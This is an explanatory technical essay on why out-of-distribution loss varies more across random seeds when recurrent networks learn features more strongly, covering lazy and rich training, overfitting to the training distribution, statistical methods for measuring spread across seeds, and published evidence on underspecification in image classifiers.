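# Overfitting to the training distribution as an explanation of why out-of-distribution behaviour varies more under stronger feature learning

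## The finding and the ideas needed to judge it

A neural network starts training with random weights, so two networks with the same design, task and settings end up with different weights. Both may reach the same error on the training task, but on other inputs one may still answer well while the other fails. This matters to engineers and also to neuroscientists, who use trained networks as models of brain circuits and have often drawn conclusions from a single network.

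In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied what makes such differences larger or smaller. They trained groups of 50 recurrent networks on small memory and movement tasks, stopping each network when its training loss (its average error on the training task) reached a fixed threshold. They then tested each network on delays or trials twice as long. Groups with stronger feature learning, meaning that training changed their internal representations more, had a higher average loss on the longer trials, and their losses varied more from one network to the next. To explain this, Huang and colleagues "hypothesize that stronger feature learning exacerbates overfitting".

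Their wording varies in strength. One sentence states flatly that stronger feature learning leads networks to overfit the training distribution, while an appendix has the results "potentially reflecting" overfitting. In both places the evidence is the raised loss on longer trials, which is the very thing that overfitting is supposed to explain. A later summary, by Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, keeps the hypothesis and adds that strong feature learning may make networks "hypersensitive" to shifts in their inputs. (One sentence there has behaviour on the longer trials converging under stronger feature learning. The next paragraph and the original results have it diverging.)

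### Seeds

A seed is the number a computer uses to generate all the random choices in a training run. *PolyPythias* (2025), a comparison of fifty language-model training runs, lists two such choices: the initial weights and the order of the training data. "Across seeds" means across runs that differ only in their seed.

Changing either the starting weights or the data order is enough to make training runs end up different. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five language models varying only the starting weights, five varying only the data order, and five varying both. The standard deviation of the final loss was about 0.0076, 0.0072 and 0.0082 respectively. If the two sources had been independent and additive, varying both would have given about 0.0105. Estimates from five runs are rough, but these suggest that holding one source fixed removes little of the variation.

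### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one time step at a time and carries a memory forward. The memory is a list of numbers, the hidden state. In the basic networks that Huang and colleagues used, it has 128 entries, starts at zero, and changes at each step t by the rule

h(t) = tanh( W_h · h(t−1) + W_x · x(t) + b ).

Here x(t) is the current input, W_h and W_x are tables of weights, b is a list of constants, and tanh squeezes every entry into the range between −1 and 1. A readout then forms the output as a weighted sum of the hidden state. Training adjusts all these weights to reduce the squared difference between the output and the correct answer. (For the feature-learning comparison Huang and colleagues rescaled the rule, but its logic is the same.)

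The network applies the same rule at step 20 as at every other step, so it can run for any number of steps. But training corrects errors only at the durations it covers.

### Tests inside and outside the training distribution

In delayed discrimination, for example, which is one of the four tasks, the network receives a pulse with a strength between 2 and 10, waits 5 to 20 steps, receives a second pulse, and must report which pulse was stronger. These ranges and the rule for drawing from them make up the training distribution. A new trial with a delay of 12 steps is an in-distribution test, even if the network has never received that exact pair of pulses. A trial with a delay of 40 steps is an out-of-distribution (OOD) test.

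*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) calls a problem in-distribution when the processes that generate the training and test data are indistinguishable, and out-of-distribution in every other case. A longer delay, a pulse of strength 15 and a noisy input therefore all count as out-of-distribution, and a network may pass one of these tests and fail another. Huang and colleagues tested longer trials, which they call temporal generalisation. They point out that the same measure would work for input noise, but their finding about feature learning concerns duration and should not be extended to other shifts without further tests.

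Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, examined the activity inside networks trained on nearly the same task, with delays of 5 to 24 steps. One network stored the first pulse by letting its activity nearly come to rest, at a different point for each pulse strength. Another, with identical settings, stored it by cycling its activity around a loop. Both performed well in training. The looping showed in the second network's output only when Turner and colleagues raised the pulse strengths and delays beyond the training range. The training task allowed both solutions, a condition known as underspecification.

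### Lazy and rich learning

We can see how far training changes a network's internals in a model with two weights. Let the output be a·w·x. The weight w turns the input x into an internal feature, w·x, and the readout weight a scales that feature into an output. Suppose the task is to return the input unchanged, so training has to bring the product a·w to 1. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) analysed a general form of this model in *Get rich quick*. They showed that when both weights learn at the same rate and the steps are very small, training leaves the difference a² − w² unchanged. The starting value of this difference and the requirement that a·w = 1 therefore determine the final size of each weight.

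Suppose one network starts at a = 0 and w = 10. It ends at a ≈ 0.1 and w ≈ 10.0005, so training has barely changed the feature and has only learned how much to scale it. A second network starts at a = w = 0.1 and ends at a = w = 1, with a feature ten times its original size. The two networks give exactly the same answers, but the first learned in the lazy regime and the second in the rich regime. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) says that representations "remain static" in the lazy regime and "evolve dynamically" in the rich one. Real networks can fall anywhere between the two regimes.

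With a single input, the feature can only grow or shrink. With several inputs, w is a list of weights whose direction determines which mixture of inputs the network responds to. Kunin and colleagues found that a network of the first type begins by rescaling its initial feature and only slowly turns it toward the task. A balanced network with tiny starting weights turns its feature first and then scales it up.

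The seed sets the starting direction, so one would expect lazy networks, which keep more of their random starting features, to differ more from each other. Huang and colleagues found this pattern in the networks' internal activity on the training task, which was more alike across seeds under stronger feature learning. Loss on the longer trials, however, varied more across seeds under stronger feature learning, which is why it needs a special explanation.

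The term "lazy training" goes back to Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. It describes a network that behaves throughout training like its linear approximation around the starting weights. Earlier work had tied this behaviour to very large networks, but Chizat and colleagues showed that it depends on the scale of the output. Multiplying the output by a large number lets the network fit the data with tiny changes to its weights.

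Huang and colleagues vary the same scale in the opposite direction, by dividing the output by a number γ (gamma). A larger γ forces stronger feature learning because the weights must move further to produce the same output. In the two-weight model, suppose both weights start at 1. Subtracting the starting output and dividing by γ gives an output of (a·w − 1)·x/γ. To return x, the product a·w must reach 1 + γ, so each weight moves from 1 to about 1.005 when γ = 0.01, and to 3 when γ = 8.

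Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, named the two ends the "kernel" and "rich" regimes and asked which solution training reaches in each when many solutions fit the training data perfectly. For a simple linear model, they proved that very large starting weights (the kernel regime) lead to the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, and vanishingly small ones (the rich regime) lead to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. For a single training example with inputs 2 and 1 and target 2, the kernel regime gives the coefficients 0.8 and 0.4, the rich regime gives 1 and 0, and both fit the example exactly. On a new input of 0 and 1, the kernel solution outputs 0.4 and the rich solution outputs 0. The regime can therefore change behaviour away from the training data even when training loss is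 zero in both cases.

Whether rich or lazy training works better can depend on the type of network. When Chizat and colleagues forced a widened image classifier into the lazy regime, its test accuracy was 61.7%, against 89.7% for the ordinary version. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020) found in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* that convolutional networks, the usual type for images, did better with feature learning, whereas plain fully connected networks generally did better when lazy. These were in-distribution tests, so they don't show how either regime behaves on longer delays.

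### Two senses of overfitting

Overfitting usually means fitting the particular examples in the training set too closely. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), a study of image classifiers, measures it as the gap between accuracy on training and test examples, and treats a shift in the data distribution as a separate cause of lost accuracy. A memory network trained repeatedly on the same 200 delayed-discrimination trials, for example, could memorize the answers and then fail on a new trial with a delay of 12 steps. Testing it on new trials from the training distribution would reveal the overfitting.

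That check does not detect overfitting to the distribution itself. Suppose a network trains on unlimited fresh trials with delays of 5 to 20 steps, and its stored value for the first pulse drifts upward by 0.03 per step. If the first pulse has strength 6 and the second has strength 7, the stored value is 6.6 after 20 steps, so the network still answers correctly. After 40 steps it is 7.2, which exceeds 7 and makes the answer wrong. Fresh trials with delays of 5 to 20 steps would rarely reveal this fault. In a network trained from another seed, the stored value might drift downward and cause errors on different trials.

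*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction when it classifies what networks learn. An overfitting feature works on the training examples but fails on new ones from the same distribution. A shortcut feature works on both and fails only when the distribution changes. In the paper's demonstration, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. It did very well on new images with the same layout. When position no longer predicted the shape, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the location and ignored the shape.

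Sequence length can act as a shortcut too. In *Sequence Length is a Domain*, Variš and Bojar (2021) describe "length-based overfitting" in translation models. Translation quality dropped on sentences of unfamiliar length because the models kept producing output of the lengths found in their training data.

A network overfits to the training distribution, in this second sense, when fitting that distribution's peculiarities worsens its performance elsewhere. A failure on longer trials does not by itself show this, because the drifting network above may never have had a better memory. Showing it requires a comparison, for instance with the same network earlier in training.

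Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) make such a comparison in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*. They trained a recurrent language model on stretches of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) and tested it on longer text at several points during training. It maintained its performance on longer text until it had received at least 7.5 times the training that a standard rule recommends for a model of its size, and then it failed. They attribute this to overfitting to the limited set of hidden states that arise early in a text. In related models, 500 more training steps, about 0.1% of the original amount, fixed the problem by starting from a wider range of hidden states. Both the late onset and the small amount of training needed to fix the problem are better explained by overfitting than by the task being too hard.

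### What remains to be settled

Nobody has yet made that kind of case for the networks of Huang and colleagues. Their explanation requires that the rise in spread is real, that it comes from feature learning, and that it reflects overfitting. The first is uncertain because the average loss and its standard deviation rose together, and a few badly failing networks among 50 can raise both. The second is uncertain because Huang and colleagues increased the learning rate in step with γ, so the groups differ in more than how far their features moved. Showing the third would take good scores on fresh in-distribution trials, and some sign that training achieved them at the expense of performance on longer trials.

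Task difficulty is an obvious rival explanation to overfitting. It means the error or variability that comes from the task or test itself, however the network was trained. For example, holding a memory for twice as long may be hard for any network. In the experiments, making the training task more complex also strengthened feature learning but reduced the spread across seeds. If feature learning widens the spread through overfitting, something in the more complex tasks must have more than offset that effect.

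## Measuring how far seeds differ out of distribution

Testing whether seeds differ more under stronger feature learning requires reducing 50 trained networks to one number. That number depends on the distribution shift, the quantity recorded for each network, the number of seeds and the statistic. Some choices can increase the measured spread even when the networks' outputs disagree no more than before.

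### Which shift to test

Huang and colleagues doubled the delay in delayed discrimination and the length of the whole trial in their other three tasks. A longer delay requires the network to hold one value for longer. In path integration, where the network tracks a position from speed and direction, a longer trial gives small errors more steps to build up. Outputs also range from −5 to 5 in path integration but from −1 to 1 in delayed discrimination, so an error that is the same fraction of the range gives a squared loss 25 times as large in path integration. We can therefore compare the spread between groups trained on the same task, but not between tasks.

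Testing at 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 2 times the training length, instead of at a single length, would also show at what length the networks begin to differ. If the groups already differ in spread at the training length, the longer trials cannot be the only cause of that difference.

The test trials are also a random sample, which adds noise. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, analysed two ways of drawing them. If each network gets its own fresh test set, the variance of the measured scores is σ² + v, where σ² is the variance between the trained networks and v is the noise from the draw of test items. A larger test set reduces v but not σ². If all networks are tested on the same set, its overall difficulty affects them all alike, and their scores can vary much less. In one example, 25 language models classified the same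 872 sentences. The usual formula for v gave 3.6 times the variance observed between the models, because all 25 got the same 82% of the sentences right. A shared test set is therefore better for comparing networks, although the results then apply to that particular set.

Even on a shared test, each network does well on some items by luck, which inflates the spread. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, proved this and derived a correction. For n test items, the estimated variance between networks is

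n/(n−1) × [ V − (v₁ + … + vₙ)/n² ],

where V is the variance of the networks' average errors and vᵢ is the variance, across networks, of the error on item i. Jordan derived it for answers that are right or wrong, but the same algebra holds for squared errors. For fully trained image classifiers it cut the standard deviation from about 0.15% to 0.033%. A computer can generate memory trials on demand, so for these tasks it is simpler to test on several thousand trials, until the correction hardly matters.

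### What to record for each network

Huang and colleagues recorded one OOD loss per network, its mean squared error on the longer trials. Their measure of behavioural variability is the standard deviation of these losses,

σ_OOD = √[ (1/N) · Σ (Lᵢ − L̄)² ],

where Lᵢ is the loss of network i, L̄ is the average loss and N is the number of networks.

The standard deviation of the loss across networks is easy to calculate, but squared error is the same whether an output is too high or too low. Suppose that on one trial one network's output is 0.3 too high and another's is 0.3 too low. Both have a loss of 0.09, so the standard deviation is zero, even though their outputs are 0.6 apart. We can measure this disagreement directly by taking the squared difference between each pair of networks' outputs on each test trial, then averaging over trials and pairs. In this example, the result is 0.36.

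Calculating disagreement requires the networks' outputs. Saving them for 50 small networks takes very little storage, and anyone can calculate the other statistics from them later. The spread across seeds can depend heavily on the quantity measured. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds in how often a network's answers are provably stable under small input changes. An earlier study of other networks found a standard deviation of 0.1% for plain accuracy.

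### Why the mean and spread of a squared loss rise together

Consider one test trial, and write a network's error on it as b + e. The shared error b is the same for every seed. The seed-specific error e differs from network to network, and we assume that it follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance s². The loss is

(b + e)² = b² + 2be + e².

The average of e is zero and the average of e² is s², so the mean loss is b² + s². For the spread, b² is the same for every network and adds nothing. The term 2be has variance 4b²s², and e² has variance 2s⁴. The two are uncorrelated because the Gaussian is symmetric, so their variances add, and the variance of the loss is

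4b²s² + 2s⁴.

The shared error b appears in this formula, even though it is identical in every network, because the loss squares the sum of the shared and seed-specific errors. When b = 0.1, networks with seed-specific errors of +0.1 and −0.1 have losses of 0.04 and 0, a gap of 0.04. When b = 0.3, the same seed-specific errors give losses of 0.16 and 0.04, a gap of 0.12.

The table compares four cases. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

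| Shared error b | Seed-specific s | Mean loss | Standard deviation of loss | Coefficient of variation | Mean squared difference between two networks' outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.024 | 1.22 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.062 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.098 | 1.22 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.141 | 1.41 | 0.18 |

Raising b from 0.1 to 0.3 with s fixed at 0.1 makes the mean loss five times as large and the standard deviation two and a half times as large, though the outputs disagree exactly as much as before. Huang and colleagues found that σ_OOD and mean loss rose together. This could therefore come from a fault that all the networks share, such as a memory that fades on long delays, or from real disagreement. The last row shows the effect of real disagreement, with b kept at 0.1 and s raised to 0.3. The mean loss is again 0.10, but the standard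 deviation is more than twice as large as when b was raised to 0.3.

Dividing the standard deviation by the mean, which gives the coefficient of variation, does not solve the problem. The coefficient falls by half when only the shared error grows, so the seeds appear to agree more. When b and s double together, it stays at 1.22 even though the outputs move further apart. The coefficient is useful when scores differ mainly in scale. Huang and colleagues use it for training loss, where it was between 3.5% and 13.4% across their feature-learning conditions, but they use the plain standard deviation for OOD loss.

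Where a paper gives only the mean loss m and the variance V of the losses, we can solve the two formulas for the seed-specific part:

s² = m − √(m² − V/2).

For m = 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.062, this gives an s of about 0.1, as it should. The check is rough because it assumes Gaussian errors and a single trial. The equation has no solution when the coefficient of variation exceeds √2 (about 1.41). A larger value means the assumptions have failed, often because a few networks did very badly.

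#### Averaging over many test trials

A real OOD loss averages over many trials, so the effect of shared error on the spread depends on whether a network's seed-specific errors on different trials are related. If they are independent, they average out over enough trials, and σ_OOD approaches zero because every network has nearly the same loss, even though the outputs still disagree on each trial. If they have covariance c between trials, averaging reduces the spread, but it still grows with the shared error b. The variance of the average loss then approaches 4b²c + 2c² as the number of trials grows. For c = 0.0025, a quarter of s² in the example, raising b from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the standard deviation from about 0.011 to 0.030.

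Jordan found that in ordinary image classifiers, errors on different test images were nearly independent across runs. On images from shifted distributions, accuracy varied much more between runs, so the errors there must have been correlated. Errors in a recurrent network with a drifting memory should also be correlated, since the drift affects every trial.

The direction of the errors also matters, because a shared error increases the spread in loss only when seeds differ in the size of that same error. Suppose the correct output is +1 on half of the trials and −1 on the other half, and all networks give outputs that are 0.3 too close to zero. If seeds differ in how much their outputs shrink, with s = 0.1, the standard deviation of the loss is 0.062, as before. If they differ instead by a constant offset, upward in some networks and downward in others, the offset increases the error on half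 of the trials and reduces it on the rest. The standard deviation is then 0.014, however large the shared shrinkage is.

### Separating shared error from disagreement

The formula for the mean loss is a simple case of a standard result. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, apply it to shifted data. For squared error, the expected OOD loss is

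average over test inputs of [ bias² + variance ].

The bias is the gap between the correct answer and the average output of all networks that the training procedure could produce. The variance is the average squared distance of a single network's output from that average. In the example, these are b and s². The mean loss therefore includes the disagreement between seeds, so it would rise if the disagreement grew, even if the bias stayed the same. Unlike this variance of outputs, σ_OOD² is a variance of losses and depends on b.

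Ramé and colleagues wanted to know when it helps to combine several networks. For an average of M networks, the expected loss becomes

bias² + variance/M + (M−1)/M × covariance,

where the covariance measures how far two networks deviate in the same direction. (They average the networks' weights instead of their outputs, which adds a further term for how far apart the weights are. Recurrent networks with unrelated starting weights do not suit this, so here one should average outputs.) For networks with independent seeds the covariance is zero.

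We can use this to separate the two parts. With b = 0.3 and s = 0.1, the average loss of 50 individual networks is about 0.1000. If we average their outputs on each trial before calculating the loss, it is about 0.0902. The difference, 0.0098, is almost exactly s², and the remaining 0.0902 is almost entirely shared error. Doing this at each value of γ would show which part increases with stronger feature learning. If all 50 networks had the same data order, averaging would not remove any deviation due to that order, and we would wrongly count it as bias.

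Ramé and colleagues also connect bias and variance to the kind of shift. Bias grows when the correct answer to a given input changes or when test inputs lie outside the training range, while variance grows as the input distribution moves away from the training distribution. Doubling the delay keeps the rule for the correct answer but uses inputs that never occur in training, so it could raise both. Their result for variance assumes networks in the kernel, or lazy, regime, so it doesn't predict how variance changes as feature learning gets stronger.

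### Looking at the whole distribution

A standard deviation is also very sensitive to a few bad networks. Suppose that successful networks always have a loss of 0.02 and failed ones a loss of 0.52. With one failure among 50 networks, the mean is 0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.07. With five failures they are 0.07 and 0.15, and with 25 they are 0.27 and 0.25. The mean and standard deviation rise together until half of the networks fail, after which the standard deviation falls.

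Seeds do sometimes split into groups like this. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of transformers on addition problems of length up to 35 and tested them at length 40. At many network sizes, the accuracies formed a high and a low cluster. The clusters remained when the researchers measured a continuous loss instead, so the all-or-nothing scoring of accuracy did not cause them.

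For data of this kind, Zhao and colleagues report the share of runs that pass a threshold and, separately, the average among those runs. The median and the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the losses) are also useful, since a few failures barely change them. Zhao and colleagues checked for two clusters among 80 language models with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far the data depart from the best-fitting distribution with a single peak. With 50 networks, the test could easily miss a cluster of two or three failures, so it is worth plotting every loss as well. Huang and colleagues plot the full distributions in an appendix, along with the mean against the standard deviation.

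### How many seeds, and which test

A standard deviation calculated from N networks has a relative standard error of roughly

½ · √[ 2/(N−1) + κ/N ].

Here κ is the excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian distribution and positive for one with heavier tails. If the losses are Gaussian, the error is about 10% with 50 seeds and about 24% with 10.

Squared losses are usually not Gaussian, even when the outputs are. In the example with b = s = 0.1, the excess kurtosis κ is about 6.7, and the error with 50 seeds is about 21%. Real networks can have tails nearly as heavy. Knopov and Shvai analysed 1,000 small image classifiers that differed only in their seed, and the accuracies had an excess kurtosis of 5.4 because a minority did much worse than the rest. At that value, the error with 50 seeds is about 19%.

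These errors limit which differences we can detect. If losses are Gaussian, the standard deviations of two groups of 50 seeds must differ by a factor of about 1.3 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. With tails like those of the image classifiers, the factor is about 1.7. Small samples may also contain no failures. If 5% of seeds fail, a group of 10 has a 60% chance of including none, and a group of 50 has an 8% chance.

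#### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap gives an interval for the standard deviation without assuming a Gaussian. We draw 50 networks at random from the 50, allowing repeats, and recalculate the standard deviation. We repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The same procedure works for the ratio of two groups' standard deviations or for the disagreement between outputs.

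Resampling whole networks is essential. In simulations of differences between two training methods, Knopov and Shvai found that when seeds mattered most, resampling only the test items gave "95%" intervals that contained the true difference about 53% of the time, regardless of the number of runs. Resampling both networks and test items raised this to 84% with two runs per method and 94–95% with five to eight. Standard deviations depend more on rare, extreme networks than averages do, so they need more than five to eight runs. Resampling also cannot reveal a kind of failure that no network in the sample shows.

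#### Testing for a difference in spread

The F-test compares two variances, but it is unreliable when the data are not Gaussian. The Brown–Forsythe test is more robust. It replaces each network's loss with its distance from the group median, then tests whether the average distance differs between groups.

A positive result shows that the losses are more spread out in one group, but not that the networks disagree more, since a larger shared error would produce the same result. To test whether they disagree more, we can score each network by the average squared distance between its outputs and the mean outputs of its group, and compare these scores between values of γ with a bootstrap.

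#### Pairing seeds

Networks can be trained from the same initial weights at every value of γ. Huang and colleagues did this at least for the flip-flop task, a memory task in which the network holds the last signal on each channel, and plotted how far each starting network moved as γ increased. If some initial weights give poor results at every γ, comparing runs that share initial weights removes that effect from the comparison between γ values.

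The analysis has to account for the pairing, so a bootstrap has to resample seeds and keep all the networks from each seed together. A correlation can also test directly whether the spread differs between two conditions. If X and Y are the losses of the same seed under the two conditions, the covariance between X + Y and X − Y equals the variance of X minus the variance of Y, so a correlation between the sums and the differences indicates unequal spread.

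Pairing by seed helps only if a seed has similar effects in both conditions, and it may not. When Knopov and Shvai compared two ways of training an image model, the networks' scores on individual images correlated at 0.878 when the seeds matched and 0.876 when they differed, so matching the seeds made almost no difference.

#### Showing that two groups are equal

The overfitting explanation also requires that networks at high γ do as well as the others on fresh trials from the training distribution. Failing to find a difference is weak support for this, because a small experiment will miss most differences. The alternative is an equivalence test, which checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference in means lies entirely between −δ and δ, where δ is a margin chosen in advance to be too small to matter.

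Knopov and Shvai calculate that each group needs about 17·τ²/δ² networks for an 80% chance of success when the groups really are equal, where τ is the standard deviation of the losses and δ is the margin. Fifty networks per group are enough for a margin of about 0.6 standard deviations, while a margin of 0.5 takes about 69. If the estimate of τ comes from a small pilot, it is safer to use the upper end of its confidence interval. In their trials with five pilot runs per group, using the estimate itself gave a success rate of 66%, and using an upper bound raised it to 80%.

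### Separating initial weights, data order and evaluation noise

These statistics don't show which random choice caused the spread. *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) separates the causes for image generators. It uses the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones; lower is better. A generator starts each image from random noise, so even a fixed network gets a slightly different score each time it generates a new set of images.

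They trained 25 networks with different seeds and scored each one ten times. A single network's ten scores had a standard deviation of 0.137 on average, which is the evaluation noise. The 25 networks' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.438. Evaluation noise adds a variance of only 0.137²/10 to those averages, about 1% of the variance between networks. Scoring one network many more times would have given a precise result for that network but no information about the larger variation between seeds.

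They then trained further groups in which only one random choice varied:

| What varied between training runs | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.438 |
| Noise added during training | 0.336 |
| Initial weights | 0.294 |
| Data order | 0.221 |
| Nothing except rounding differences in the hardware | 0.047 |

Rounding differences alone made the final weights differ by 5–6% of their size, but the scores hardly changed. So networks with clearly different weights can behave almost identically on a given measure.

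If the three sources acted independently, their variances would add, giving a standard deviation of about 0.50, more than the 0.438 observed. An interaction between sources would explain the difference. For example, if some initial weights do well with one data order and badly with another, that effect appears both when only the weights vary and when only the order varies, so adding the two variances counts it twice. The same double counting could explain why, in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, varying one source alone gave nearly as much spread as varying both.

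With about 25 networks per group, however, each standard deviation is uncertain by about 14%, so the gap between 0.50 and 0.438 could be due to chance. In a second experiment, which gives better evidence, Dufour and colleagues combined each of 10 sets of initial weights with each of 15 pairings of data order and training noise. The set with the best average came first in only 5 of the 15 pairings, and the rankings from two different pairings had an average correlation of 0.36. Which initial weights did best therefore depended heavily on the data order and training noise.

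A similar grid for recurrent networks could combine ten sets of initial weights with five streams of training trials, making 50 networks, the number that Huang and colleagues trained for each condition. These networks add no random noise when they produce an output, so evaluation noise comes only from the choice of test trials, and a large shared test set would make it small. Repeating the grid at each γ, with the same initial weights and streams, would show whether stronger feature learning makes networks more sensitive to their initial weights, to the trials they receive, or to particular combinations of the two.

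## How much seeds have differed in published studies

Networks that differ only in their seed usually get almost the same score on new data from the training distribution, but their scores vary much more on other data. In the image classifiers described below, the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was roughly 2 to 22 times as large on shifted data as on data from the training distribution. None of the studies in this section set out to vary the strength of feature learning, so they show how much spread is ordinary but cannot show that feature learning causes it.

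### Underspecification

Suppose a model's output is p·x₁ + q·x₂, the correct answer is x₁, and x₂ is 0 in every training example. Training brings p to 1 but leaves q at its random starting value, because q never affects the loss. Every seed then reaches zero loss on the training examples and on new ones from the same distribution. But on an input with x₂ = 1, each model's error is its value of q, which varies by seed.

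In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Incidental choices such as the seed then determine which predictor training produces. If the predictors behave differently on other data, we can't tell from a good in-distribution score how the one we trained will behave there.

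One example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the number of days D that person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. The values β = 0.2 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.1 per day, and so do β = 0.6 and D = 2. But the model predicts that 15% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair, and 1.5% with the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

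They contrast underspecification with structural failure, in which a model can do well in training only by using something that misleads it elsewhere. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks help predict the diagnosis in the training images, so the most accurate classifier has to use them, and retraining with another seed would produce the same fault. In the terms used earlier for squared loss, a purely structural failure raises the shared error b, while underspecification raises the seed-specific error s.

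Underspecification can occur without feature learning. The model with weights p and q has no internal features to learn, and D'Amour and colleagues found the same effect in a network whose first layer stays at its random starting weights and only the readout is trained. In the limit of very large networks and datasets, any two random first layers gave the same in-distribution error. Yet for each network there was a small constant shift of the inputs that tripled its error and hardly affected a network with a different random first layer. Because D'Amour and colleagues chose each shift to harm one particular network, the result proves that seeds can differ when features stay fixed, but it doesn't show how much they differ under ordinary shifts.

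D'Amour and colleagues found the same effect in a less contrived case, linear models in medical genetics, where the arbitrary choice was the set of inputs rather than the seed. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a model can use any one of them to represent its group. The researchers built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure with different representatives. The predictors did about equally well on British patients but varied far more on patients from other backgrounds, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135.

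### Image classifiers

Scores vary between seeds even without a distribution shift, and Jordan argues that most of this variation is harmless. Jordan trained a small classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. On the 10,000 test images, the best and worst networks were 1.4 percentage points apart. When Jordan split the test images into two halves, the quarter of networks that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. Their advantage was nearly all luck with particular images, so picking the best seed would barely help on new photographs.

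Jordan traced this luck to a pattern in how the networks label images. Among the images that 30–40% of the networks label "cat", 30–40% are cats. For classifiers with two classes, Jordan proved that this property produces a variance in test accuracy of about E/(2n), where E is the average error rate and n is the number of test images, even if all the networks are equally good. With an error rate of 5% and 10,000 test images, the standard deviation is 0.16 percentage points, so a spread of this size does not by itself show that some seeds produce better networks than others.

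Different seeds produce real differences in accuracy under a distribution shift. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and tested them on several other collections. D'Amour and colleagues did the same with 50 standard networks (ResNet-50) and 30 larger ones (BiT), which shared pretrained weights but differed in how their final training on ImageNet began and proceeded. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across networks, in percentage points.

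| Test images | Jordan, 1,000 networks | D'Amour and colleagues, 50 ResNet-50 | D'Amour and colleagues, 30 BiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (no shift) | 0.034 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet-V2, a new sample meant to match ImageNet | 0.071 | | |
| ObjectNet, objects in unusual settings | 0.179 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-R, which includes many drawings | 0.181 | | |
| ImageNet-Sketch, sketches | 0.257 | | |
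| ImageNet with altered brightness | | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| ImageNet with motion blur | | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet with altered contrast | | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| ImageNet, pixelated | | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Jordan's figures exclude luck with particular test images and those of D'Amour and colleagues include it, so the columns are not directly comparable. But this luck cannot explain the larger values. If errors on different images were independent, it would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points on 50,000 pixelated images, and the observed standard deviation was 2.4 points.

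The spread did not simply follow the average. The ResNet-50 networks did poorly on both ObjectNet (25.9% on average) and pixelated images (19.7%), but the standard deviation was twelve times as large on the pixelated images. So not every shift produces the joint rise in mean and spread that Huang and colleagues found.

A seed that gave high accuracy under one shift did not necessarily do so under another. Jordan found no detectable correlation between accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch and on ObjectNet. The strongest correlation between any two datasets was between ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, which both contain sketches, but accuracy on one explained only 14% of the variance in accuracy on the other. In the networks of D'Amour and colleagues, the correlation between ordinary ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on each kind of altered image was too weak to distinguish from zero, although a sample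 of 30 or 50 networks could easily miss a modest correlation.

Networks with similar accuracy can also give different answers for the same images. On ObjectNet, the ResNet-50 networks had nearly equal accuracies, but two of them disagreed on 51% of the images on average. On ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object, they disagreed on 25%. Part of the increase comes from the networks' lower accuracy on ObjectNet, since two wrong answers can differ.

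D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences in a system meant for clinical use. They trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from training. Performance varied more on these images than on the standard test, and the smaller number of new images did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007).

Jordan writes in the main text that the cause of the extra variation is unknown. An appendix links the variation to an analysis of logistic regression by Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024), in which seeds differ more on kinds of input that never occur in training, because the output there depends more on the starting weights. The weight q in the earlier example behaves this way. A delay of 40 steps is also a kind of input that never occurs in training, so we should expect some spread across seeds on longer trials at any value of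 γ.

#### Training settings that change the spread

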